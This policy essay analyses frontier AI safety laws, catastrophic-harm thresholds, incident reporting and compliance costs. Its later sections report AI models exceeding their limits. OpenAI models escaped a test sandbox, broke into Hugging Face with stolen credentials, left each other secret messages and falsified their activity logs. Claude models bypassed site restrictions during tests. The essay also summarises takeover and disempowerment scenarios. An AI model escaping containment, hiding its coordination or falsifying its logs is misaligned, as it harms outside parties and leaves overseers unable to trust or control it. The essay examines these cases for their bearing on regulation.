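Even if it was a frontier model, its developer could argue it contributed little. Segal said that the other steps relied on ordinary methods such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials, and that "none of it required a model". That is a good argument against blaming AI for the theft as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether the tool's own step was material. If the attackers withdrew the money through a computer they had reached with the tool's help, the tool contributed to the theft, although they might have found another way in.

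The hackers may also have used AI. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. If they did so here, the developer of that model would face a separate question about its contribution. But experts' beliefs about the hackers' usual methods are weak evidence about any particular theft.

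The list of model behaviors is probably the biggest obstacle. The theft didn't involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also doesn't look like a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, because people appear to have planned and directed it over several months. A lawyer could look only at what the AI tool did on October 20 and ask whether anyone at Binance was supervising it, but the attacker presumably was supervising it.

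The remaining category is evasion of control. Binance did lose control of its tool, but a model that follows the instructions of whoever has access to it hasn't clearly evaded anyone's control. The argument would be stronger if the attackers had tricked the model into ignoring Binance's instructions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lawyer could instead argue that the tool helped release a "cyber weapon", if that term covers the malicious software that the attackers used.

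Automated laundering doesn't change the answer. According to Greig, the blockchain security firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought this was probably automation with human oversight, not an AI agent. Even laundering by an agent acting alone would not have fitted the list easily, because the list covers theft and extortion but does not mention money laundering.

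The theft was therefore probably not a materialized catastrophic risk under the state laws, although the amount stolen was more than six times the threshold. That may be the right result, since a law about AI shouldn't cover every large crime in which someone used an AI tool. But the causation test and the list decided it, not the amount, and both depend on how someone describes the model's part in the theft.

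A developer assessing this risk in September would have had even more freedom in describing it. It could have written "an intruder misuses a company's AI assistant", for which a few million dollars would be a reasonable guess at the loss, or "a state-backed group turns an exchange's AI assistant against it", for which the loss could be billions. Since October, a developer would find it difficult to call the second version unforeseeable.

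### How people have gamed other fixed lines

Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% in a company's results is immaterial. In a 1998 speech, Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors within a percentage limit and then argued that the errors were too small to matter. SEC staff responded the next year with Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, which accepts 5% as a first step but says that companies and auditors can't rely on a percentage alone. They also have to consider whether a small error turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast or increases managers' pay, and whether several small errors are material together.

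Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found that American companies reported unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They estimated that 30% to 44% of the firms that would otherwise have reported a small loss had managed their earnings to show a profit. Later researchers, including Durtschi and Easton (2005), attributed at least part of the pattern to how such studies scale earnings and select companies, so the true share may be lower.

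When only projects above a certain size need an environmental review, builders and landowners have a reason to split them. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for setting thresholds based on area alone for projects such as peat extraction and forestry, without ensuring that people couldn't avoid review by splitting a project. California's courts have dealt with the same tactic without a numeric threshold. In a 1988 case, the University of California had reviewed only the effects of moving researchers into about 100,000 square feet of a building, although it expected to occupy all 354,000 later. The state's Supreme Court held that the review should have covered the expected expansion.

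Cash reporting is the closest parallel to the extortion campaign. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits into smaller ones to avoid the reports. Congress made this a crime in 1986. Banks must also add together transactions that they know are by or for the same person on the same business day. The AI statutes lack a counting rule of this kind.

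These cases make gaming by AI developers plausible, but they aren't evidence that any developer has done it. The incentives also differ. A bank customer who stays below $10,000 avoids a report to the government, and an executive who avoids a small loss may keep a bonus. A developer that finds a catastrophic risk might face embarrassment and the cost of safeguards under its own framework, but current state laws wouldn't stop it from releasing the model. But a forecast is easier to adjust than a bank deposit and harder for outsiders to check.

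### Who could catch a slanted description

The state laws' ban on false or misleading statements is one check. Suppose a developer's staff estimated that the extortion campaign would cost $2 billion, but the developer reported only a loss of $5 million per firm in its published summary. The attorney general could argue that the summary was misleading even though the number was correct. If nobody at the company had added up the losses, the good-faith exception would make that case much weaker. Companies may therefore be safer if they don't look for the less favorable description or write less about it.

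The FRONTIER Act would address selective wording more directly. It would forbid a developer to "convey a false impression" in the report that accompanies a new model about any subject the report must cover. The government would have to show that the developer did so knowingly, which could be difficult when the dispute is about how to define an incident. The bill allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day a violation continues as a separate one. If leaving a misleading report online is a continuing violation, 100 days could cost up to $100 million.

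Someone also has to discover the problem. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final amendments removed them, according to a California Legislature analysis.

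The yearly audits in Illinois's act would be a more regular check. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor will examine whether the developer has complied with the act and has adequate internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could notice that a developer had skipped a scenario it promised in its framework to assess. But treating 400 attacks as 400 incidents isn't a compliance failure if neither the act nor the framework specifies how to count them.

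The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have a better chance of catching this. Unlike the Illinois auditors, they would judge whether the risk controls themselves are adequate, and they would report at least every six months. They could ask for unredacted records and would have to disclose any material limit on their access. Each report would go to the Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't review the official version first. A verifier who thought the campaign was one incident could say so and recommend safeguards.

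The developer would still choose which licensed verifier to hire, and might look for one whose way of counting favors it. The bill tries to limit this by requiring verifiers to show their independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary's advance review of their methods would also help, but only if it covered how verifiers set incident boundaries, choose comparison cases and treat bad outcomes, as well as technical tests.

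Defenders of a fixed number can also reply that a vague standard is no harder to game. If the law covered any "unreasonable risk", a company could choose a mild version of the extortion campaign, emphasize the model's benefits and call the remaining risk reasonable. With a fixed number, a critic can at least multiply 400 by $5 million and ask why the company didn't do the same.

One experiment suggests that the reply is only partly right. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked experienced preparers of financial statements to classify a lease. Those given a precise rule were more likely than those given a general principle to choose the classification that made the company's finances look better. Auditors and decades of enforcement back accounting principles, so a vague AI standard might not restrain companies as well. But the result suggests that people can treat a precise threshold as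 permission to stop just short of it.

Developers could remove much of the freedom in describing scenarios by writing counting rules into their frameworks before they assess a model. For example, a developer might commit to counting attacks by one group using the same tools within 90 days as one incident, and to reporting the chance of a loss above $1 billion as well as the typical loss. The state laws don't require such rules, but large developers must follow their frameworks, so a rule would have legal force once the company published it.

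## Harms that fall below the line

A developer could follow fair counting rules and still leave out most of the harm that people now blame on AI. Much of it is sub-threshold harm, where each incident stays below 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, however large the total becomes. Other harm builds up over years without any incident, or involves neither casualties nor damaged property.

### Deaths and break-ins that happen one at a time

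In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case, so neither case has established how much the chatbots contributed.

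Those suits allege six deaths. Even if they alleged 60, each death would be a separate incident, nowhere close to the threshold. Dropping the single-incident rule wouldn't make the law cover them either, because the deaths don't fit its list of model behaviors. California treats encouraging a suicide as a different crime from murder, and the list includes only murder, assault, extortion and theft.

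OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate shows how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harms, and ChatGPT may help some of them. But with that many people, a small change in how a model responds could plausibly cause or prevent more than 50 deaths.

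Cyberattacks follow the same pattern. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access to personal data in the first half of October 2026, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily average rose from ten to roughly 52. The 2,094 incidents since April affected a cumulative total of about 260 million people, which is twice Japan's population because many people were counted more than once.

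The regulator's count doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. *Double Trouble* (2026), from the news site Nippon.com, attributes many of them to AI tools, and *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes the wave in both countries as AI-powered. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported a marked rise since September in attacks using automated tools. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

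Six of the Japanese breaches affected more than 10 million people each. Even a breach that large would probably not count as catastrophic in California. A breach affecting 10 million people would have to cause more than $100 in property losses per person, and it isn't clear that copying a name and address counts as taking property. The list would exclude the attacks anyway if people directed them. That exclusion is a large omission if, as one published estimate suggests, low-skill attackers account for 73% of the cyber harm a powerful model adds.

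### Why count one incident at a time

Without the single-incident rule, harm could be added up across incidents, and almost any popular product could exceed a threshold of 50 casualties. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, so every large carmaker's products contribute to far more than 50 deaths a year. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would probably pass the threshold too, so calling a harm "catastrophic" would mostly reflect how widely the product is used.

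Large incidents also deserve special attention, even when small ones do more harm in total, because they can be harder to respond to. After a tenth similar death, a company can change its product, a family can sue and a legislature can act, but an engineered pandemic might leave no second chance. A single disaster can also overwhelm hospitals that could have treated the same number of patients over a year.

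Society can learn from small harms only if somebody is counting them. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that it had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Each heart attack looked like an ordinary one, and researchers found the pattern only by comparing large groups of patients. Drug regulators therefore collect reports by product as well as by incident.

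An AI model resembles a drug in that millions of people use the same one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. If such an update harmed 200 people in 200 cities, the harms would share one cause and one remedy. To count them together under the single-incident rule, a lawyer would have to argue that the update itself was the incident.

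### Counting over twelve months

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes the advocacy group's model liability bill. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, counted "per event or over any 12-month period". It is less strict than the state laws when harm comes from a single event, since 60 deaths alone would not meet its threshold, but much stricter about repeated events because it adds up their harm over 12 months.

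Suppose a model causes nine deaths a month in unrelated incidents. The state laws would never treat them as catastrophic, but the institute's rule would add them together, reaching 108 after a year. The rule covers any 12-month period, not just a calendar year, so a company can't stay below the threshold because the deaths fall on both sides of New Year's Day. Harm of $900 million a year would still never qualify, even after a decade.

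The main problem with an annual total is that it depends on how many people use a product. If two chatbots each cause one death a year for every 5 million users, the one with 100 million users causes 20 deaths and the one with a billion causes 200. Only the second would cross the threshold, although both are equally dangerous to each user. That may be acceptable in a liability law, where a company pays for the harm it has caused. In a risk assessment, the rate of harm per user would be more informative, perhaps alongside the total.

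Someone would also have to establish that the model caused each death. This is hard for even one suicide, and a yearly count would require it about a hundred times. Statistical evidence might show that a model had caused roughly 100 extra deaths without showing which ones, as often happens with drugs and pollution. For annual counting to work, a legislature would need to decide whether such evidence was enough.

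### Harm that builds up without an incident

Counting over a longer period or lowering the threshold from 50 people to five wouldn't help with harms that are neither casualties nor property damage. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs among the risks that had already had real effects. The committee's staff also warned that persuasive chatbots could undermine democratic institutions. A faked recording that changed an election result could do enormous damage without injuring anyone or destroying property.

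Some researchers think that harms below the threshold can lead to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust over many years, until a shock that society could otherwise have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

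Her main scenario begins with manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information ignore it, and governments busy with crises at home fail to coordinate.

The attack on the power grids would easily exceed the statutory threshold, so a developer should assess it. But how much harm it would do depends on the condition of society at the time. If the assessor assumes that hospitals have working backup systems and that people believe emergency broadcasts, the estimate will be too low for a society that has lost both. Smaller harms can therefore affect the size of a risk above the threshold, even if nobody has to assess them separately.

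Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes that separate bodies monitor particular sectors and share their findings, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI. This seems sensible, but a legislature couldn't yet turn her hypothesis into a threshold, because she doesn't identify a point at which accumulated harm becomes critical and acknowledges that finding early warning signs is an open problem.

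Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that might happen without any shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing workers has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If it came to rely on taxes from AI companies' profits, that reason would weaken. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't, and wealthy AI companies could use their influence to block political attempts to reverse the trend.

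The economy might grow throughout gradual disempowerment, so there could be no loss of property to measure. No developer would necessarily be responsible for much of the change, either. An assessment of one model would reveal little about it, and national figures such as the share of income that goes to workers would be more useful. Even a much broader definition of "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 would do little about the problem, because the act applies to individual companies and their individual models.

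Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that in both accounts each change reinforces the next, with too little attention to the strikes, political movements and new laws through which people might resist and slow the process. In one sign of such resistance, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

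The objection is a fair criticism of forecasts that simply extend current trends, but Kulveit and colleagues don't ignore opposition. They discuss boycotts, strikes and regulation, and argue that people will lose the economic power that makes these effective. The main disagreement is over whether people will lose that power before they organize, and neither paper has the evidence to settle it. Jedlička doesn't find the prospect of resistance reassuring either, since he expects that it could bring serious social conflict.

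### Does catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some civil-society groups object to prioritizing catastrophic risks over existing harms. In March 2023, after a widely signed letter called for a pause in training powerful AI, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute. They wanted people to focus on the exploitation of workers, the concentration of power and other existing harms, not on imaginary "powerful digital minds". That October, more than 100 organizations and individuals told the British prime minister that his AI safety summit had marginalized the people AI already affected, such as workers fired by an algorithm.

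The claim that concern about catastrophic risks crowds out concern about immediate harms is partly testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments don't rule out that the two concerns compete for legislators' limited time.

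California's record shows little sign that attention to catastrophic harms crowded out work on lesser ones. The coalition supporting SB 53 included civil-society and labor groups, according to the Assembly committee. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that other state measures dealt with companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

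The best defense of a narrow definition is that other laws already cover smaller harms, and often do it better. A judge in a wrongful-death case can examine one family's evidence in detail. Civil rights agencies know more about biased hiring than an emergency services office does. If every frontier AI framework had to cover these subjects as well as biological weapons, companies might write hundreds of pages of generic promises, and the state would have trouble checking any of them.

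But the other laws that cover these harms often apply to someone besides the developer. Fraud law applies to the person who ran the scam, and California's breach-notification law requires the hacked company to warn its customers. Neither requires an AI company to estimate how many more scams or break-ins its next model will make possible. This gap is considerable for low-skill cybercrime but smaller for suicides, where the developer may also be the operator and can be a defendant.

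### What developers must report below the threshold

The state laws require developers to report some smaller incidents, including a single injury that results from loss of control or the theft of a model's weights. In Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain.

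The injury requirement still excludes many events that a safety official would want to know about. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report the theft unless somebody was hurt, and by then the copies could have spread widely. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that the requirement was a concession to opponents, limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm".

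In the summer of 2026, an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face tested the rule. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were in an isolated environment with access only to a service that fetches software. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between OpenAI's machines until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test and used stolen credentials to break in. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and shut the attack down days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

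On August 10, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of $1 billion in damage. The only other possible ground for a report was the rule on deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. That rule requires no injury, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

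That exclusion is less clear than the official implied. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, but investigators from the research nonprofit METR later found that the models had also left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because a hacking test isn't designed to elicit false logs. The state would then have to decide whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk, which is at least plausible for models that had just attacked another company.

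Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because the bill would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. Those incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways its user hadn't requested. Lawmakers can therefore use a high threshold to define catastrophe and still require reports of events that make one more likely. After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

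Anthropic disclosed similar events in July, when it said that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behavior by its Claude models. They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and informed the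 White House and the agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report any of the October cases. The public knows about them because Anthropic chose to publish them, and a company that kept quiet about similar cases would look safer. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose could therefore be worse than not comparing them at all.

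### Europe's lower levels

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets reporting deadlines for companies that voluntarily sign it to show compliance. These deadlines apply even if an incident harms only one person.

| Event involving a model | First report under the EU code | Report under California's act |
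|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | no separate category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | 15 days, if theft of weights causes a death or injury |
| One death | 10 days | 15 days, if theft of weights or loss of control caused it |
| Serious harm to one person's health | 15 days | 15 days for a bodily injury with either of those causes |

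California also requires reports of harm above the catastrophic threshold and of the deception described above. The EU's last level includes serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that the duty to report applies even when a company only reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

Under these rules, a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could be reportable within ten days, even if the model was only an indirect cause. The theft of a model's weights would be reportable even if no one was injured. The Hugging Face attack also looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, although a company might dispute whether the code covers a model it hasn't yet released in Europe.

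The lower levels could lead officials to spend their time on weak cases and miss an important one. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have talked to many people who later die for unrelated reasons, and a cautious company might report any death that follows a troubling conversation. A company that reads "reasonably suspects" narrowly would send fewer reports, so the totals could again make the more cautious company look worse. But unlike the American frontier laws, the EU's rules at least provide a way to notice a pattern of single deaths.

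### What an assessor can learn from a near miss

In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. NASA set up a confidential reporting system for the whole industry in 1976, partly in response.

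A rule like SB 53's would not have required United to report its near miss, because nobody was hurt. But the near miss was the best available evidence about a coming accident that killed more than 50 people. Assessors of AI models need such evidence even more than airlines did, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from and they have to estimate each step toward one separately.

For an escaped model, the steps might be leaving the test environment, breaking into another company and then doing severe damage. Before the Hugging Face attack, an assessor could only guess how likely the first two were. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the message board where others were coordinating, and 700 joined the attack. After that, an assessor would find it hard to justify a probability close to zero. But they shouldn't assume a 58% chance that an agent will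 join any such attack, because these agents were influencing each other and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that would normally be on.

Not every small harm helps predict a larger one. Personal injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery were falling before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Similarly, the number of suicides linked to chatbots is little help in estimating the risk of an engineered pandemic, and a developer could reduce those suicides without affecting the pandemic risk.

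It may make sense to treat harms below the threshold differently depending on why they matter. Stolen weights, escapes from test environments and falsified logs are possible steps toward a catastrophe, so they belong in a law about catastrophic risk even if no one is hurt. The federal FRONTIER Act would go some way toward this by dropping the injury requirement for theft and loss of control. Suicides, scams and privacy breaches matter because of the harm they cause directly, and lawmakers can deal with them separately, as long as someone keeps track of the total harm.

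Brookings describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building an evidence base for later regulation. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Its first summary could leave out the attack on Hugging Face unless the office changes its view of what qualifies as a critical safety incident.

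## Small firms and the cost of compliance

Under the state laws, a high harm threshold gives small AI companies almost no benefit. It leaves fewer risks to study, but the coverage thresholds already exempt small companies from assessing catastrophic risk.

Suppose a startup with $80 million in annual revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report giving basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also follow the rules on incident reports and, outside New York, the rules on whistleblowers. It doesn't have to write a frontier AI framework or summarize any risk assessments.

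If legislators cut the casualty figure from 50 to five, this startup would still not have to write an assessment, though it might have to report a few more kinds of accident. If they instead dropped the revenue limit, it would have to write a framework, assess every listed risk and send the state regular summaries. Neither change would affect a company that only builds an app on someone else's model.

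The harm threshold mainly saves work for the largest developers, and how much it saves depends on how far legislators move it. A company testing whether its model could help make a pathogen would run much the same tests for a threshold of 25 people as for one of 50. With no threshold, it would have to consider every small theft an unsupervised model might commit, which would be far more work. Other parts of a framework, such as cybersecurity and internal governance, cost about the same wherever the threshold is.

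### How the coverage thresholds changed

| Text | Companies with the main duties |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | trained a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| SB 53, amendments of July 16, 2025 | the same, with annual revenue above $100 million |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | spent at least $100 million on computing power |
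| State laws as they now stand | trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |

SB 53's revenue limit had reached $500 million by September 2, 2025, according to a California Legislature analysis. Amendments printed on September 5 then created the two tiers of frontier developer. Together, these changes removed most duties from a company with $300 million in revenue but added some for a company with $50 million, which the July amendments would have exempted completely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that the stricter duties were for companies with more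 resources.

New York Governor Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the act's spending test with California's revenue test. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes the spending test as aimed at companies training at very high cost.

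The two tests treat well-funded startups differently. By April 2025, Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion without releasing a product. New York's original test would have covered the company once it had spent $100 million on computing power. Under the current state laws, it could spend the whole $3 billion on training and still not count as large. It would then have no duty to assess the risks of using its model internally, even though internal use may be the largest source of risk at a company with no customers.

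The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sets the revenue limit for its first tier at $50 million over three years. The states' limit of $500 million a year is 30 times as high. But a company has to exceed both the revenue and the spending limits, so one with no revenue would again escape the main duties.

In one respect, the bill would also be harsher on small frontier developers than state law is. The states penalize only large developers for failing to publish or report, but the federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day would apply to every frontier developer.

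It therefore matters who counts as a frontier developer. In California, a developer qualifies only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The federal bill's definition is less clear, and it counts the original training when someone modifies an existing model. A lawyer could argue that a startup became a frontier developer by making small changes to a huge model it had downloaded. Copying California's wording would prevent this.

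### What compliance might cost

California's fiscal analyses estimate SB 53's cost to the state, but not to companies. In August 2025 the state's Department of Justice expected to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly for eight staff positions, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final bill moved much of that work to the Office of Emergency Services, and a later California Legislature analysis put that office's costs in the low millions of dollars a year.

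Gluck explains that New York will recover the costs of its regulatory program from large frontier developers, which must register every two years and pay a share. Small frontier developers will pay nothing. If the program cost $5 million a year and ten companies split the cost equally, each would pay $500,000 a year.

The closest official estimate of the compliance burden on companies is for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) but never finalized. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or owning very large computing clusters, would have had to report to the government every quarter. The department estimated that this would take all companies combined 5,000 hours of work a year. It thought that zero to 15 companies exceeded the limits, all with ample resources, and concluded that the rule would not significantly affect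 small businesses.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At about $100 an hour, a rate that California's economists used for lawyers, that is roughly $33,000 a year. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the department that its estimate was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 per company, about 17 to 24 times the $33,000 figure.

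None of these estimates is very reliable. Wan's company doesn't train frontier models, and the trade groups had an interest in a high figure. Official estimates have a poor record too. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal estimates of paperwork in 2018, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The proposed rule also asked only for the results of safety tests companies had already run, so the estimates leave out the cost of running new ones. For a company that hasn't run any, testing could easily cost more than the paperwork.

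Even the highest of these figures is small next to the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024, and $815,500 is 1.2% of that. Compliance is a greater burden for a company that trains one large model and then has to report for years on little revenue.

The total cost of compliance depends heavily on how many businesses a rule covers. For California's privacy rules, state economists estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year and cost about $6,800. Their estimates for all businesses ranged from $89 million to $354 million, and the higher figure implies that about 52,000 businesses would need an assessment. By comparison, if 15 AI developers each spent $815,500, the total would be about $12 million.

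Compliance will also add less cost for established developers than for new ones. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A new competitor would have to create those practices, so the law could give existing companies an advantage if it didn't exempt smaller ones. Anthropic also defended the bill's exemption for smaller companies, which it considered less likely to build powerful models.

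### What trade groups and investors wanted

The main trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, told legislators that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, and that the bill ignored those risks while placing significant costs on responsible developers. Their complaint was nearly the opposite of the common fear that AI regulation will crush startups. The groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

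Following the groups' advice on size literally would increase the burden on small firms, because every frontier developer would need a framework. The harm threshold would then start to save small firms some work. The groups' members include some of the largest technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had the same duties.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has been cited as an example of a risky small developer. But DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained the base model for R1, its best-known release of early 2025, with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of SB 53's computing threshold. Removing the law's revenue limit would not have brought that model under SB 53. Legislators would have had to lower the computing threshold, which would have covered many more companies.

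The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, warned that using computing costs to identify risky models could cover harmless systems and miss smaller models with real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. The objection is reasonable, but the obvious remedy is to test what models can do, and a small company would have to pay for those tests before it knew whether the law applied to it.

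Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. After Newsom signed SB 53, its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that the act made some allowance for startups but said that regulating how companies develop AI could squeeze startups out and entrench the largest firms. This seems exaggerated for the act as it stands. Few startups have trained a model large enough to be covered, and those that have need only write a short report and follow some rules about incidents and staff. The argument is stronger as a prediction that later laws will extend the heavier duties to startups.

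The number of covered models will probably grow even if the laws don't change. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a $70 million training run would cost about $17 million after four years, which many more startups could afford. Small firms would then depend much more on the revenue limit for protection.

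### Does a small company make a model safer?

Neil Chilson, who thinks SB 53's costs exceed its benefits for companies of all sizes, argues in *More on SB 53* that the revenue limit contradicts the act's reasoning. If the danger comes from what a model can do, a model trained with 10^26 operations is just as dangerous when a lean startup trains it. Chilson sees a practical case for the exemption, since expensive compliance programs could protect large companies from competition, but he considers the exemption a political compromise.

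Chilson is right about the risk itself. Revenue partly reflects how many people use a company's models, so it may be a fair guide to how much fraud or ordinary cybercrime those models enable. But it is a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack, which needs only one capable user, or of a model escaping from the company's own computers. A small company may also have weaker security and fewer safety staff.

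The exemption can still make sense as a starting point. If large companies have nearly all the most capable models, a law that covers only them addresses most of the risk and gives officials fewer reports to read. This argument weakens as smaller companies catch up, and the legislature itself found that they may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Newsom similarly warned, when he vetoed SB 1047, that smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous.

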